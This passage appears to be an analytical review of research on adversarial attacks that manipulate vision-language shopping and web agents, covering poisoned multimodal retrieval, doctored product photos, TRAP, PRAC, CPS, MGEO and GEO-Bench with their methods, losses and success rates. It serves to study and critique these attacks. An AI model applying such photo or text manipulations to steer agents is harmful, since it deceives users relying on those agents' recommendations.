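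Some details are also harder to fake than others. Changed colours misled the VLMs 87% of the time, compared with 58% for changed counts and 54% for changed layouts. Even when a VLM could answer correctly without any image, a poisoned image changed its answer to the attacker's in 62% of cases.

Retrieval would probably be harder in practice. CLIP returned the poisoned image 89% of the time in a COCO collection of 1,000 photos but 67% among 30,000, and many real collections are far larger. Liang and colleagues also describe adding the poisoned images to general photo collections, so a poisoned image of a rooster may not have had to compete with the genuine photo they edited to make it. Their rates exclude the 27% of questions for which the first edit failed, though an attacker can try again before publishing anything.

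### How much access each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the victim's models | Items added per question | Collection size | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | None | 5 image–text pairs | 481,782 | 100% of the top three places | 98% |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | Retriever's weights | 5 image–text pairs | 481,782 | 97% of the top three places | 90% |
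| One Pic, gradients | Weights of retriever and VLM | 1 image | 1,000 | First in 40–100% of runs | Not given as a rate |
| One Pic, unrelated surrogates | None | 1 image | 1,000 | 0% | None, as the page was never retrieved |
| One Pic, generated pages | None | 1 image | 1,000 | First in 20–100% of runs | Not given as a rate |
| Vis-Poison | None | 1 image | 30,000 | 57–88% | 40–65% |

Vis-Poison, the dirty-label attack and One Pic's generated pages are fully black-box. The clean-label attack uses the retriever's weights, so it is black-box only towards the VLM. One Pic's gradient results need the weights of both the retriever and the VLM. When Shereen and colleagues had only the retriever's weights, the retriever returned the page first in 76% of runs, but the VLM's answers were no closer to the false answer than in a failed attack. When they had only the VLM's weights, the answers' similarity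 to the false answer rose to 0.85, but the retriever never returned the page.

The successful black-box attacks on answers use visible content rather than transferred pixel noise, and each prepares its items for a known question. Covering many questions with one image is much harder. One Pic generated pages designed to come up for every question, but they never reached the top five results.

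## Changing what an item seems to be, and how much the agent likes it

After a listing reaches the page, the agent still has to select it. A seller who can change only the photo can try to cause misrecognition, in which the agent mistakes a cheap watch for an expensive one. The seller can also try to change the agent's preference, so that it favours the cheap watch over the others even though it may identify the watch correctly. Misrecognition can work even if the agent's judgement is sound, because only its identification of the item is wrong. Experiments that support one kind of attack are therefore weak evidence about the other.

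### A candy watch that registers as an Apple Watch

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* bases its threat model on an imaginary attacker, the "perception oracle", who can show people one picture and the model another. For example, shoppers see a $50 watch while the model receives a picture of a Rolex and evaluates it as it normally would. A real attacker approximates this with a transfer attack computed on public CLIP encoders, using a Rolex photo as the target. The altered photo must also look like a routine upload to anyone who later inspects the listing.

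The oracle gives an upper bound on how much misrecognition can raise the selection rate. Suppose an agent picks a seller's watch 10% of the time when the listing shows the watch's own photo, and 35% of the time when it shows a photo of a genuine Rolex. Even an attack that always makes the agent mistake the watch for a Rolex can't raise the rate above 35%, because the agent would still weigh the listing's title, price and position.

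The researchers ran the attack for 15,000 steps, mostly with a budget of 8/255, and tested it on commercial models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report four shopping cases:

| Altered photo | Made to resemble | Alternatives | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 watch | Rolex Submariner | $440 Casio G-Shock | Every model switched from the G-Shock to the $50 watch |
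| Candy watch, placed in a real listing | Apple Watch | Other Amazon results for "smart watch" | ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch |
| $400 Apple Watch | Toy candy watch | $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch | Most models switched to the Samsung |
| Worn-out shoes | Nike Air Jordans | New shoes | Grok recommended the worn-out shoes |

The Atlas case comes closest to the running example, because Atlas is a browser agent that OpenAI built for ordinary users. The researchers took a screenshot of search results, replaced one product's photo with the altered candy watch, and asked Atlas for a recommendation. Atlas picked the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors. But Atlas only gave advice about a screenshot, and didn't search the shop or put anything in a cart.

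The account of these shopping cases omits the number of trials, and each case rests on a single altered photo. One success in one trial is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Five successes in five trials would raise that lower limit to 55%. The $50 watch is stronger evidence because several models switched to it, but they all saw the same photo, so we can't infer much about how often the attack would work on a different watch.

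The Atlas case also lacks a clean baseline. Atlas might have recommended that listing even with its original photo, because of its title, price or place on the page. The two-watch tests don't have this problem, since every model preferred the more expensive watch before the attack.

These cases therefore show that misrecognition is possible on recent commercial models, but not how often it happens. Some attackers need little more than that possibility because, as the researchers point out, they can try several photos on a private account and publish only one that works. A seller who does this still has to guess which competing listings will appear on the real page.

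The agent's explanation can also reveal the attack. When Grok recommended the worn-out shoes, it called them Air Jordans, which an attentive buyer would notice. But a buyer who lets the agent complete the purchase may never read the explanation.

### How TRAP redraws an image

TRAP, by Kang and colleagues, aims at preference. It tries to make an image more attractive to the agent while keeping its subject recognisable. Instead of adding faint noise to the pixels, it redraws the image with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The procedure has six steps:

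1. CLIP converts the image and a positive text into embeddings. The text can be flattering, such as "premium quality", or simply a caption.
2. A small network splits the image's embedding into a common part, which holds features related to the text, and a distinctive part, which holds details such as colour and structure.
3. Another network produces a layout mask, a map of the regions that matter most for the edit. A segmentation model then narrows the mask to the foreground.
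4. Stable Diffusion redraws the image, guided by the common part of the embedding.
5. The attack computes three losses and adjusts the embedding to reduce their weighted sum. It repeats the redrawing and adjustment 20 times.
6. The attacker shows the result to the victim model beside its competitors, counts how often the model picks it, and starts another round if the count is too low.

The weighted sum in the fifth step is

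L = λ₁ · LPIPS(x, x₀) + λ₂ · [1 − cos(e, t)] + λ₃ · ‖d − d₀‖².

Here x is the redrawn image and x₀ is the original. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, so it is low when the images look alike. The middle term falls as the edited embedding e approaches the text's embedding t. The last term keeps the distinctive part d close to its original value d₀. Kang and colleagues warn that without this term, every picture of an apple might turn into the same generic red blob.

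The published algorithm averages the whole layout mask into one number and multiplies the common part of the embedding by it. Averaging removes the location information, so at this step the mask controls how strong the edit is but not where it applies, despite its name.

### What TRAP's 100% measures

Kang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on three open models (LLaVA-1.5-34B, Gemma 3 8B and Mistral Small 3.1). The best baseline, a query-based attack called SPSA, reached at most 36%. Redrawing the images with Stable Diffusion without the optimization reached at most 24%.

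TRAP counts an image as a success if it wins more than 25 of 100 four-way trials, so these figures are not selection rates. An image with a true selection rate of 25%, an even share among four images, passes this test about 45% of the time by chance.

TRAP also gets repeated attempts, because it keeps the best result from up to 20 rounds. If the trials that end the search also decide whether the attack succeeded, luck plays a much larger role. The table shows the chance of passing at least once when the attack doesn't change the image's true selection rate at all:

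| True selection rate | One test | Five tests | Twenty tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 9% | 37% | 84% |
| 25% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

An image that the model picks only 20% of the time, less than an even share, would probably pass within 20 tests. Running new trials after the search would remove this advantage, but the description of the procedure doesn't mention any.

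But luck probably doesn't fully explain the result. The experiments started from what Kang and colleagues call "bad images", which passed only 14% to 21% of the time, and the baselines mostly failed under the same criterion. TRAP therefore seems to have improved weak images until they attracted roughly an equal share of choices, and perhaps far more. We can't tell from the 100% alone whether the model picks an image 30% of the time or 90%.

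Kang and colleagues respond with a second test that uses stricter thresholds. They raised the required share above 25% and report that the success rate stayed high. This is the right kind of check, because an image with a true selection rate of 25% would almost never be picked in more than 45 of 100 trials, even with 20 attempts. But they show the results in a graph, without giving the numbers in the text, so it remains unclear how far TRAP exceeds an even share.

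The later NeurIPS version of the paper tests more models and makes a more cautious claim. In its abstract, Kang and colleagues add GPT-4o and Mistral 3.2 and say that TRAP "consistently induces" a change in preference, but they don't mention 100%. Their conference slides list two additional baselines. According to a third-party summary of the published paper, one of these baselines reached 85% on LLaVA, so TRAP's lead over its best competitor is much smaller than the original comparison suggests. The same summary gives TRAP's success rate as 63% on GPT-4o and 51% on shopping pages.

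### PRAC: attracting the model's attention

PRAC, by Seip and Hein, also targets the agent's preferences, but it uses the victim model's weights and doesn't rely on CLIP. It works on attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes as a VLM generates its answer. For every new token, the model assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, including those that represent the screenshot. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

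The attack increases the share of visual attention that goes to the seller's photo. For one output token and one head, the quantity to maximise is

log(attention to the target photo / attention to the whole screenshot).

PRAC averages this over the chosen tokens, heads and layers. The logarithm makes the score favour a broad effect. For example, if one head gives the photo 50% of its visual attention and another gives it 0.5%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same score as 5% from each head. A photo that gets 20% from both heads would therefore score higher.

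The attacker needs a sample answer to measure the model's attention. Seip and Hein first let the model recommend any product from an unaltered page. They then replace that product's name with the target's and have the model continue the text, so that it writes a natural-sounding reason to buy the target. The attack concentrates on the answer tokens that draw most on the screenshot, and it ignores attention heads that give the screenshot less than 5% of their attention.

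The seller doesn't know where the photo will appear or what will surround it, so PRAC averages the gradients over all five positions on the page and replaces one competing product every 50 steps. It starts with 500 steps at a single position, because optimizing for all five from scratch is harder, and then runs 2,500 steps within a budget of 8/255. Near the end, it tests several candidate photos on new competitors and keeps the one that the model picks most often. Leaving out this final step changed the selection rate by less than 3 points on a subset of 12 products and one model, Qwen3-VL.

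### How well PRAC works

PRAC reached an average selection rate of 83.7%. The next-best method, which makes the model more likely to write a recommendation of the target, averaged 61.1%. PRAC's lowest rate was 64.4%, when EvoCUA was prompted for only an action.

Seip and Hein also checked whether the attack shifted attention. The target photo's share of the attention to the final screenshot rose from about 6% to 21%. They then ranked the five products by attention and recorded the chosen product's rank. The average rank would be 3 if attention and choice were unrelated. The measured average ranged from 1.43 to 2.19 across the four models on clean pages, and from 1.03 to 1.30 under attack. EvoCUA's choices on clean pages followed attention least closely, and PRAC also influenced it least. This pattern is weak because it rests on only four models, but it is consistent with attention driving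 the choice.

Results on Kimi-VL are good evidence that PRAC does something other than cause misrecognition. When prompts asked only for an action, the model's position bias meant that it chose each clean product about 20% of the time. Making one product look like another could hardly have raised that rate, because none of the genuine photos did better. PRAC raised it to 98.9%. Seip and Hein designed PRAC to change the models' preferences, but they didn't test what the models thought the altered photos showed, so they haven't demonstrated that it works that way.

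The attack weakens under harder conditions. With half the pixel budget, the rate on Qwen3-VL fell by 34 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Seip and Hein didn't retune the method for the smaller budget, however. On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the rate was 72% to 80%, still far above the clean rate.

Another test used an accommodation site built for the study, with eight listings that each showed a price, a rating and a room type. The average rose from 11.2% to 50.5%, but results varied widely between models, with PRAC reaching 89.4% on Qwen3-VL and only 25.5% on GLM-4.6V. The extra information in the listings may have given some models better reasons to choose, but the photos were also smaller and the attack had to work in more positions.

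### From a public model to its fine-tuned copies

A seller rarely has the weights of a deployed agent, but many companies build agents by fine-tuning public models. Seip and Hein therefore computed PRAC on a public parent model and tested the photo on copies that other developers had fine-tuned. The table gives the selection rates with the parent's own rate in brackets:

| Fine-tuned copy | Parent model | Prompts with written reasoning | Prompts for an action only |
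|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Qwen3-VL | 93.3% (94.4%) | 80.0% (80.8%) |
| SEA-LION-VL | Qwen3-VL | 94.0% (94.4%) | 82.0% (80.8%) |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Qwen3-VL | 57.8% (94.4%) | 35.0% (80.8%) |
| GLM-4.6V-FDM | GLM-4.6V | 79.2% (78.8%) | 80.7% (78.1%) |

Three of the four fine-tuned models were about as vulnerable as the models they were based on. Cosmos-Reason2, which NVIDIA developed for reasoning about the physical world, was much less vulnerable. Fine-tuning can evidently change a model enough to disrupt the attack, but developers can't rely on it for protection.

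A seller who doesn't know the parent model can optimize one photo for several candidates. A photo that Seip and Hein optimized jointly for Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL scored 5 to 24 points lower than photos made for each model separately. It still worked on the fine-tuned copies, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano the selection rate stayed close to the clean baseline.

That failure makes sense because PRAC shapes the attention inside particular models, and nothing in the calculation makes an unrelated model respond the same way. The misrecognition attacks computed on public encoders have transferred better so far, changing the descriptions that many closed models gave. But two small commercial models are too few to show that attention attacks can't transfer.

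### The CLIP attacks in a more realistic shop

Seip and Hein tested TRAP and the CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues in the same mock shop. For the CLIP attack, they moved each photo towards texts such as "well-designed T-Shirt" and away from ones such as "low quality T-Shirt". The attacked photos were selected 19.7% of the time on average, against 20.7% for clean photos. TRAP did worse, averaging 17.6% and falling below the clean rate for every combination of model and prompt type. On Qwen3-VL with detailed reasoning prompts, it lowered the rate from 20.8% to 11.7%.

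TRAP's original test was easier in several ways:

| | TRAP's own test | Seip and Hein's test |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Three generated images based on the same description | Four real photos of products in the same category |
| What the model sees | Four images side by side | A full shop page |
| Size of the target | A quarter of the picture | 6.7% of the screenshot |
| What the model does | Names a letter from A to D | Recommends or clicks a product |
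| Measure | Share of images that pass 25 in 100 | Average selection rate |
| Result | 100% | 17.6%, against 20.7% clean |

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they measure different quantities. An attack could score 100% on TRAP's criterion with a selection rate only slightly above 25%. But a strong, general preference attack should have raised the selection rate in the mock shop at least a little, whereas TRAP lowered it.

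### Does similarity to praise make an agent choose an item?

TRAP assumes that a VLM is more likely to choose an image the more similar that image is to a flattering text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that it may become less true of future systems.

The premise is that a change computed on CLIP alters what the VLM perceives, and that the altered perception makes the VLM choose the item more often. Seip and Hein's retest measured only the final choice, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that CLIP embeddings don't transfer to the VLMs they studied. The CLIP attack could have made a T-shirt look slightly more durable to the model without changing which T-shirt it picked.

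Other evidence shows that changes computed on CLIP can affect models like Qwen3-VL-8B. Yuan and colleagues' attack, which also used only CLIP encoders, changed how that model described 81% of images. But the attack had twice the pixel budget, used a more elaborate method and aimed at target pictures, so it doesn't show that the simpler attack changed anything in the mock shop.

TRAP itself may also depend less on similarity than it seems. According to the third-party summary of the published paper by Kang and colleagues, removing the loss that pulls the image towards the text still left success rates of 70% to 90% on four open models. If that is right, much of the effect comes from redrawing the image and keeping the versions the victim chooses, which would work to some extent even if the similarity premise were false.

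### Why the results may conflict

None of these studies isolates the reason that CLIP-based attacks succeed in some tests and fail in others, so the following explanations are inferences.

What the attack aims for probably matters a lot, which would explain why the disguised $50 watch won while the "well-designed" T-shirts gained nothing. A photo of a Rolex gives the attack a specific target, and a model that identifies a watch as a Rolex has an obvious reason to recommend it. "Well-designed" is much vaguer because good and bad designs take many visual forms, so different encoders may associate the word with different pixels. Even a model that classified a shirt as well-designed might give that little weight.

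TRAP's first experiments also used different victim models (LLaVA, Gemma and Mistral) from the mock shop (Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V, Kimi-VL and EvoCUA). Some of the original victims may resemble CLIP more closely, but that can't fully explain TRAP's failure, because TRAP tests its images on the victim and keeps the best ones. A poor match with CLIP should make that search slower or weaker, but it shouldn't push the selection rate below the clean baseline.

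Image size may be part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues' attack worked better when the altered image took up more of the page, and product photos in the mock shop are small. But PRAC succeeded with photos of the same size and a budget of 8/255. An attack that targets the right model can therefore work on small photos, though one that has to transfer from CLIP may not.

Image quality seems to best explain TRAP's performance in particular. In its own experiments, TRAP started from bad images, and the altered versions competed with other generated images. Moving a bad image towards an accurate caption may simply repair it, and a repaired image can easily be chosen as often as its competitors. In the mock shop, TRAP started from genuine product photos, which had little to repair. Stable Diffusion often made them look unnatural, which Seip and Hein give as the reason the models avoided them.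 Their version of TRAP also used an ordinary caption of the product as the positive text, so they didn't test whether praise would have helped.

Position bias could have hidden a small gain from the CLIP attack when Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL gave no written reasons. But the attack didn't raise the selection rate when Qwen3-VL did reason about the products. The model chose the attacked photos about 17% of the time, compared with about 20% for the clean photos.

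A better experiment would have the same model describe an altered photo and choose from a page that contains it. If the description improved but the choice stayed the same, the claim about preference would be wrong. If neither changed, the attack would have failed to transfer. CPS, the attack that also alters descriptions, raised selection rates modestly in its image-only test, so a photo altered using public encoders can sometimes influence preference.

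### Edits that anyone can see

A seller can also influence an agent's preference with an ordinary image editor. In experiments by Cherep and colleagues, a single instruction to make a picture of a product, house, hotel or job candidate more appealing raised the probability that a VLM would choose it by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Their two better optimization methods, which refine the edits over several rounds, often added another 10 to 30 points.

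The tests compared an edited picture of one item with a picture of another, which is closer to a seller's situation than comparing two versions of the same photo. Each VLM saw every pair in both orders. Gemini 3 Flash judged the pictures during the optimization, but the edited pictures influenced all nine VLMs in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A seller could therefore use one public model to improve a photo for an agent that runs on another.

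Different optimization methods produced similar edits. For products, they tended to add realistic settings, dramatic lighting or people using the item, and sometimes showed what was inside it. A watch might appear on the wrist of someone at a café instead of against a white background. The edits gave houses twilight skies and neater gardens, and dressed job candidates in formal clothes.

Good edits don't always generalise, however. Cherep and colleagues turned the common themes into one set of instructions. Houses and hotels edited this way did nearly as well as those optimized individually, but for products, the instructions worked less well than simply asking for a more appealing picture. The researchers suspect that products vary too much for one set of instructions to suit them all.

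People also tended to prefer the edited pictures. In comparisons among original, lightly edited and fully optimized pictures, they chose an original about 29% of the time and one made with CVPO, the researchers' new method, about 66% of the time. Much of the effect on VLMs may therefore come from qualities that also appeal to people, so the edits seem closer to good photography than to an exploit.

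But people's choices among the optimization methods differed from the models' choices. The VLMs chose CVPO's pictures in 54% to 77% of comparisons with those of the other two methods, and pictures from a method called VTG in only 13% to 31%. People chose CVPO's pictures 52% of the time and VTG's 51%. The study's 154 participants were too few to reveal small differences, but would probably have revealed a gap as large as the one for most VLMs. The later rounds of optimization thus seem to find some features that influence models' choices much more than people's.

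These rates probably overstate the gain on a real shopping page. The VLMs saw only two pictures at a time, with no prices, ratings or competing titles. When a model changed its answer after the pictures swapped places, Cherep and colleagues could discard that comparison or analyse it separately. A shopping agent usually sees the page in one order, so in those close cases its choice may depend on the listing's position.

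## Changing the picture and the description together

The watch seller can also rewrite the listing's title and description. How much this adds to the effect of altering the photo depends on how much an agent relies on the photo and on the text, and on whether the two changes reinforce each other.

Photos and text affect a model's preferences differently even without an attack. Kim and colleagues estimated how strongly their models preferred each product on a photographed shelf, then repeated the test with a text list of product names. After correcting for measurement noise, they found a correlation of only 0.56 to 0.60 between the two sets of preferences.

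Text has been the stronger tool for attackers without the model's weights. In the full web-agent experiments by Wu and colleagues, an attacker made a GPT-4o agent carry out the attacker's goal in 40% of tasks by adding one piece of text, and in 10% by altering one photo using public CLIP encoders. The text was a prompt injection, written to hijack the model, so this comparison is weak evidence about ordinary product descriptions.

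### How CPS works

In CPS, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 plans the changes to both the text and the photo. Each round has three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the current description and the agent's last answer. It then writes a new description and two short phrases, one that the photo should resemble and one that it should not.
2. Projected gradient descent moves the photo towards the first phrase and away from the second.
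3. The agent chooses from a page with the new photo and description, and its answer goes back to GPT-4.1.

The new description has to keep the original meaning and can't make false claims. For the photo, the attack maximises

‖E(x + δ) − t⁻‖ − ‖E(x + δ) − t‖,

where E(x + δ) is the embedding of the altered photo, t that of the wanted phrase and t⁻ that of the unwanted one. The surrogates are 19 CLIP-type encoders, of which the attack uses a random 12 at each step. It also averages the gradient over random crops, so that the photo can keep its original resolution. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

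When the researchers probed Qwen, very general phrases worked best. The wanted phrase was "Best" followed by the product category, and the unwanted one was "Skip this". The seller's photo would therefore move towards "Best watch", which resembles the vague praise that failed to sell T-shirts in Seip and Hein's mock shop.

### How much the photo adds

Jiang and colleagues tested CPS on pages of eight films or eight products. The requests, such as for a romantic film or a Bluetooth speaker, were broad enough for several items to fit. For each figure below, they ran 100 rounds with a randomly chosen target. An agent choosing at random would pick the target 12.5% of the time.

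| Victim | Films, text only | Films, text and photo | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the effect comes from the text. The average selection rate is 44% with a new description alone and 48% with a new photo as well. Adding the photo raised Qwen's rate the most, by 6 to 8 points, but each rate is based on only 100 rounds, so 8 points is about 1.2 standard errors. Across all eight comparisons, adding the photo raised the rate in seven and left it unchanged in one. If the photo made no difference, all seven changes would be increases about once in 128 tries, so it probably helps a little.

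The test may also favour text. Besides the screenshot, the agent received a list of the page's elements from a separate program, which had already converted much of the visible writing into text. An agent that works only from the screenshot might give the photos more weight.

Much of the gain from text doesn't require optimization. An older attack that adds superlatives to the description averaged 40% across the same eight settings. On GPT-4.1 in the shopping test, it reached 70%, one point below the full version of CPS, but its wording is much more conspicuous.

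### Testing the claim of synergy

Jiang and colleagues claim that coordinating changes to a listing's photo and text strengthens the attack. Testing this would require measuring the selection rate of the same listings in four versions: unchanged, with new text, with a new photo, and with both. If new text alone added 28 percentage points and a new photo alone added 8, both together would have to add more than 36 to support the claim.

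The main experiment has no photo-only version. The closest substitute is the separate image-only test mentioned earlier, but in that test the researchers moved the photos towards popular search terms, such as a brand or a material, instead of general praise. An agent looking for a marble table has an obvious reason to choose one that seems to be marble, so this effect is closer to misrecognition than to a change in preference.

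With that caution, the photo-only gains allow a rough check against the shopping results:

| Victim | Text only | Gain from photo in the separate test | Expected if the gains add up | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% | 7 points | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33% | 19 points | 52% | 41% |

Both measured rates fall short of the sum. Percentage points can be a poor scale, because a rate that is already high has less room to rise. The choice models described earlier add utilities, which corresponds to multiplying odds. On that scale the expected rates are 78% and 71%, so the shortfall is larger. The figures do not support the claim of synergy, though a test with all four versions could still show it.

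The photo-only result is also much firmer for Qwen than for GPT-4.1. All the reported percentages are consistent with 170 trials each. If so, Qwen chose the target 11 times without the attack and 43 times with it, an increase that chance can't plausibly explain. GPT-4.1 went from 20 choices to 32, which might be chance. With the CLIP attack by Wu and colleagues, the count rose from 12 to 14 on GPT-4.1 and stayed at 8 on Qwen. The clean rates differed between the two attacks even on the same model, so the attacks apparently weren't tested on the same listings.

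GPT-4.1 often misread a single altered photo, although altered photos on a full page changed its choices only slightly. In another test with the same budget, Jiang and colleagues altered photos so that a cat would pass as a dog or an apple as an orange, then asked models to describe them. The attack succeeded on 62.5% of photos with GPT-4.1, 70% with Qwen and 30% with Pixtral. Some of these successes may be partial, since a description could count if it only rejected the original subject. The accurate text beside each photo on the full page may partly explain why the attack had less effect there, as accurate text also weakened the image attack in the four-picture test by Wu and colleagues.

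### MGEO: alternating between text and image

MGEO, by Du and colleagues, uses the ranker's gradients to change both the photo and its description. It first optimizes a short addition to the description while the photo stays fixed, then optimizes the photo while the new text stays fixed. It repeats this cycle so that each change can adapt to the other.

Text is harder to optimize than pixels because words can't be changed by small amounts. MGEO instead gives every possible word a score at each position in the added text. It adjusts these scores smoothly using gradients, then selects the highest-scoring word at each position. The loss rewards text that makes the desired ranking more likely and reads naturally, and it penalizes words such as "top" and "recommend".

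On lists of ten products, the average rank change was −0.73 for text alone, −1.30 for the photo alone and −2.25 for both. The two separate effects add up to −2.03, so the combination gained an extra 0.22 places. Du and colleagues conclude that the text and image reinforce each other, but their results for individual product categories are much less consistent:

| Product | Text | Photo | Sum of the two | Both together |
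|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby stroller | −0.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Basketball | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Chips | −0.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| Desk lamp | −2.2 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| Juice | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Keyboard | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Lipstick | −0.4 | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| Mop | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Non-stick pan | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Yoga mat | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

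Changing the photo and the text together gained more than the sum of their separate gains in four categories, the same in two and less in four. Without baby strollers, the average extra gain is zero. Across all ten categories, the average extra gain is smaller than its standard error of about 0.38 places. The table still shows that changing both is usually worthwhile, because doing so beat changing the photo alone in every category and the text alone in nine.

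Desk lamps are the exception. For them, changing both the photo and the text did worse than changing only the text. A joint attack could leave the photo alone, so in principle it needn't do worse. The optimizer evidently doesn't always find the best combination. It also optimizes the probability of one desired answer, which is only a proxy for the product's rank.

In one example, a set of mop pads started in ninth place, with the comment that they needed a bucket. After the attack they ranked fourth, with praise for their design but still a note that they weren't a complete mop. Another mop rose from sixth to first although its listing hadn't changed. Altering one listing can therefore help a competitor when a VLM writes the whole ranking.

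Some of the gains also require visible damage to the photo. One product rose from tenth to first, but with distortions that a shopper would easily notice. Removing the penalty on the size of the changes improved the average from −2.25 to −2.72 but made such distortions worse. When the smoothness penalty was removed too, the average fell back to −2.29. Du and colleagues suspect that the attack had then overfitted to an answer that begins with the target's name, whereas the ranker sometimes starts with an introduction.

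The study has no transfer test. The abstract of a later version by Du and colleagues repeats the claim that the joint attack substantially outperforms single-channel attacks, but doesn't mention transfer either.

The photo has a larger effect than the text in MGEO, while the text has the larger effect in CPS. Much of this difference probably comes from access to the ranker, since MGEO computes its photo changes on the ranker itself and CPS has to rely on public encoders. CPS also uses a capable language model to rewrite the description based on the agent's answers, while MGEO adds a short passage and discourages obvious promotion. The results therefore reflect the particular attacks as much as the difference between photos and text.

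### Are weights worth more than observed ranks?

*GEO-Bench* helps separate the value of different kinds of access, though only for text. Its researchers tested 15 ways of editing a description on 729 targets, mostly products. The main ranker was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. They ranked each list in ten random orders before and after the edit and took the target's median rank. The gain is

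(rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1),

so moving from last to first scores 1, and one place in a list of ten is worth about 0.11.

| Edit to the description | What the attacker has | Average gain | Places in a list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text computed with gradients, three methods | Ranker's weights | 0.013–0.031 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Added text from a single request to a language model | No access | 0.053 | 0.5 |
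| Full rewrite, six best styles of ten | No access | 0.079–0.125 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Added text from a tree search | Observed ranks | 0.179 | 1.6 |

The tree search starts with three suggestions from a language model and checks where the ranker places the target with each. It keeps up to five of the best, asks for three variations on each, and repeats this for up to five levels. On average, it needed 74 rankings per target. The single-request attack used the same language model without feedback and gained less than a third as much, so the feedback helped.

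The search's lead over rewriting is less certain. The best rewriting style combined several improvements, and its gain of 0.125 was not significantly lower than the search's 0.179 after correction for multiple comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini, the two methods were about equal. A seller who can't observe ranks may therefore lose little by asking a language model for a better description.

The attackers with access to the ranker's weights did poorly, but they didn't know which prompt the test would use, and each optimized its text under a different one. The tree search used ranks produced by the actual prompt. The result therefore shows that weights without the prompt were less useful than ranks that reflected it. Weights might still help an attacker who also has the prompt, and the researchers say the direct test would be to optimize a gradient attack on the deployed prompt.

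StealthRank, one of the gradient methods, produced texts with an average gain of 0.25 in its original evaluation. The same texts gained only 0.05 in the shared test, which changed the prompt's format and wording and averaged over product orders. The researchers didn't vary these factors separately, so the cause of the drop is unclear. MGEO's text step is adapted from StealthRank, and its text-only gain of 0.73 places (about 0.08 on this scale) could also shrink under another prompt.

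Texts from the tree search also worked on rankers it had never queried. Those found on Llama gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.187 on Mistral-7B and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini, while the gradient texts gained at most 0.034 on any of these models. Adding quotations to a description gained 0.07 to 0.18 on the language models but lowered the item's position on a reranker that scores each item separately (−0.103). If a system uses such a reranker to choose which listings the agent receives, an edit that works on the agent could keep the listing from reaching it.

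### Why photos may behave differently

If the same pattern held for images, a seller would do better to make meaningful edits and observe the results than to compute faint noise from a model's weights. The visible photo edits by Cherep and colleagues fit this pattern, since feedback from one VLM produced pictures that influenced nine. But observed ranks are much less useful for small pixel changes than for text. A language model can suggest a completely different sales pitch at every trial, so 74 trials can test a wide range of pitches, whereas small random pixel changes often leave the rank unchanged.

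Gradients may also be more reliable for photos than for added text. PRAC's photos, which Seip and Hein computed using the victim model's weights, worked almost equally well with four different wordings of the user's request. Rewording the request is a milder change than using a new ranking prompt, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a photo attack would fail as StealthRank's texts did.

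Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to a shared input can transfer between models, but changes to a model's internal representation usually don't. They start with two networks that give identical outputs but represent the input differently. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is a set of weights. The second uses a transformed representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), and has weights that compensate for the transformation. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs, but adding δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ.

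If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second, relative to the first, is roughly

√(2 / (πH)).

With 1,000 dimensions, that is about 2.5%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that many VLMs take text as a shared input, whereas an encoder and a small connecting network first convert an image, so the image acts more like a change to the internal representation. In one experiment, they used two open VLMs to compute text that would make the models answer harmful requests, then tried that text on 14 other VLMs. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that it was higher on models built on the same language model. Images transferred only when the models represented them in very similar ways.

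This would explain why PRAC, which works through a whole VLM, failed on two small commercial models, and it suggests that MGEO's photos might fail too. But it can't fully explain the results for images, because photos altered using public encoders have changed many closed models' descriptions. Text doesn't always transfer, as the gradient methods in *GEO-Bench* show. The meaning of an edit may matter more than whether it is made in words or pixels. A persuasive claim, or a photo that registers as a specific object, can mean much the same to several models, while text or noise tuned to one model may be meaningless to another.

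## From a changed ranking to a changed action

A higher score inside a model helps the seller only if the agent's program turns the model's output into a click, and several components may handle the information first. In the watch example, one model might write a caption for each photo, another choose a listing, and another check the choice before the browser puts the watch in the cart. Each can preserve, weaken or strengthen the effect of an altered photo.

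### Measuring influence as it passes through an agent

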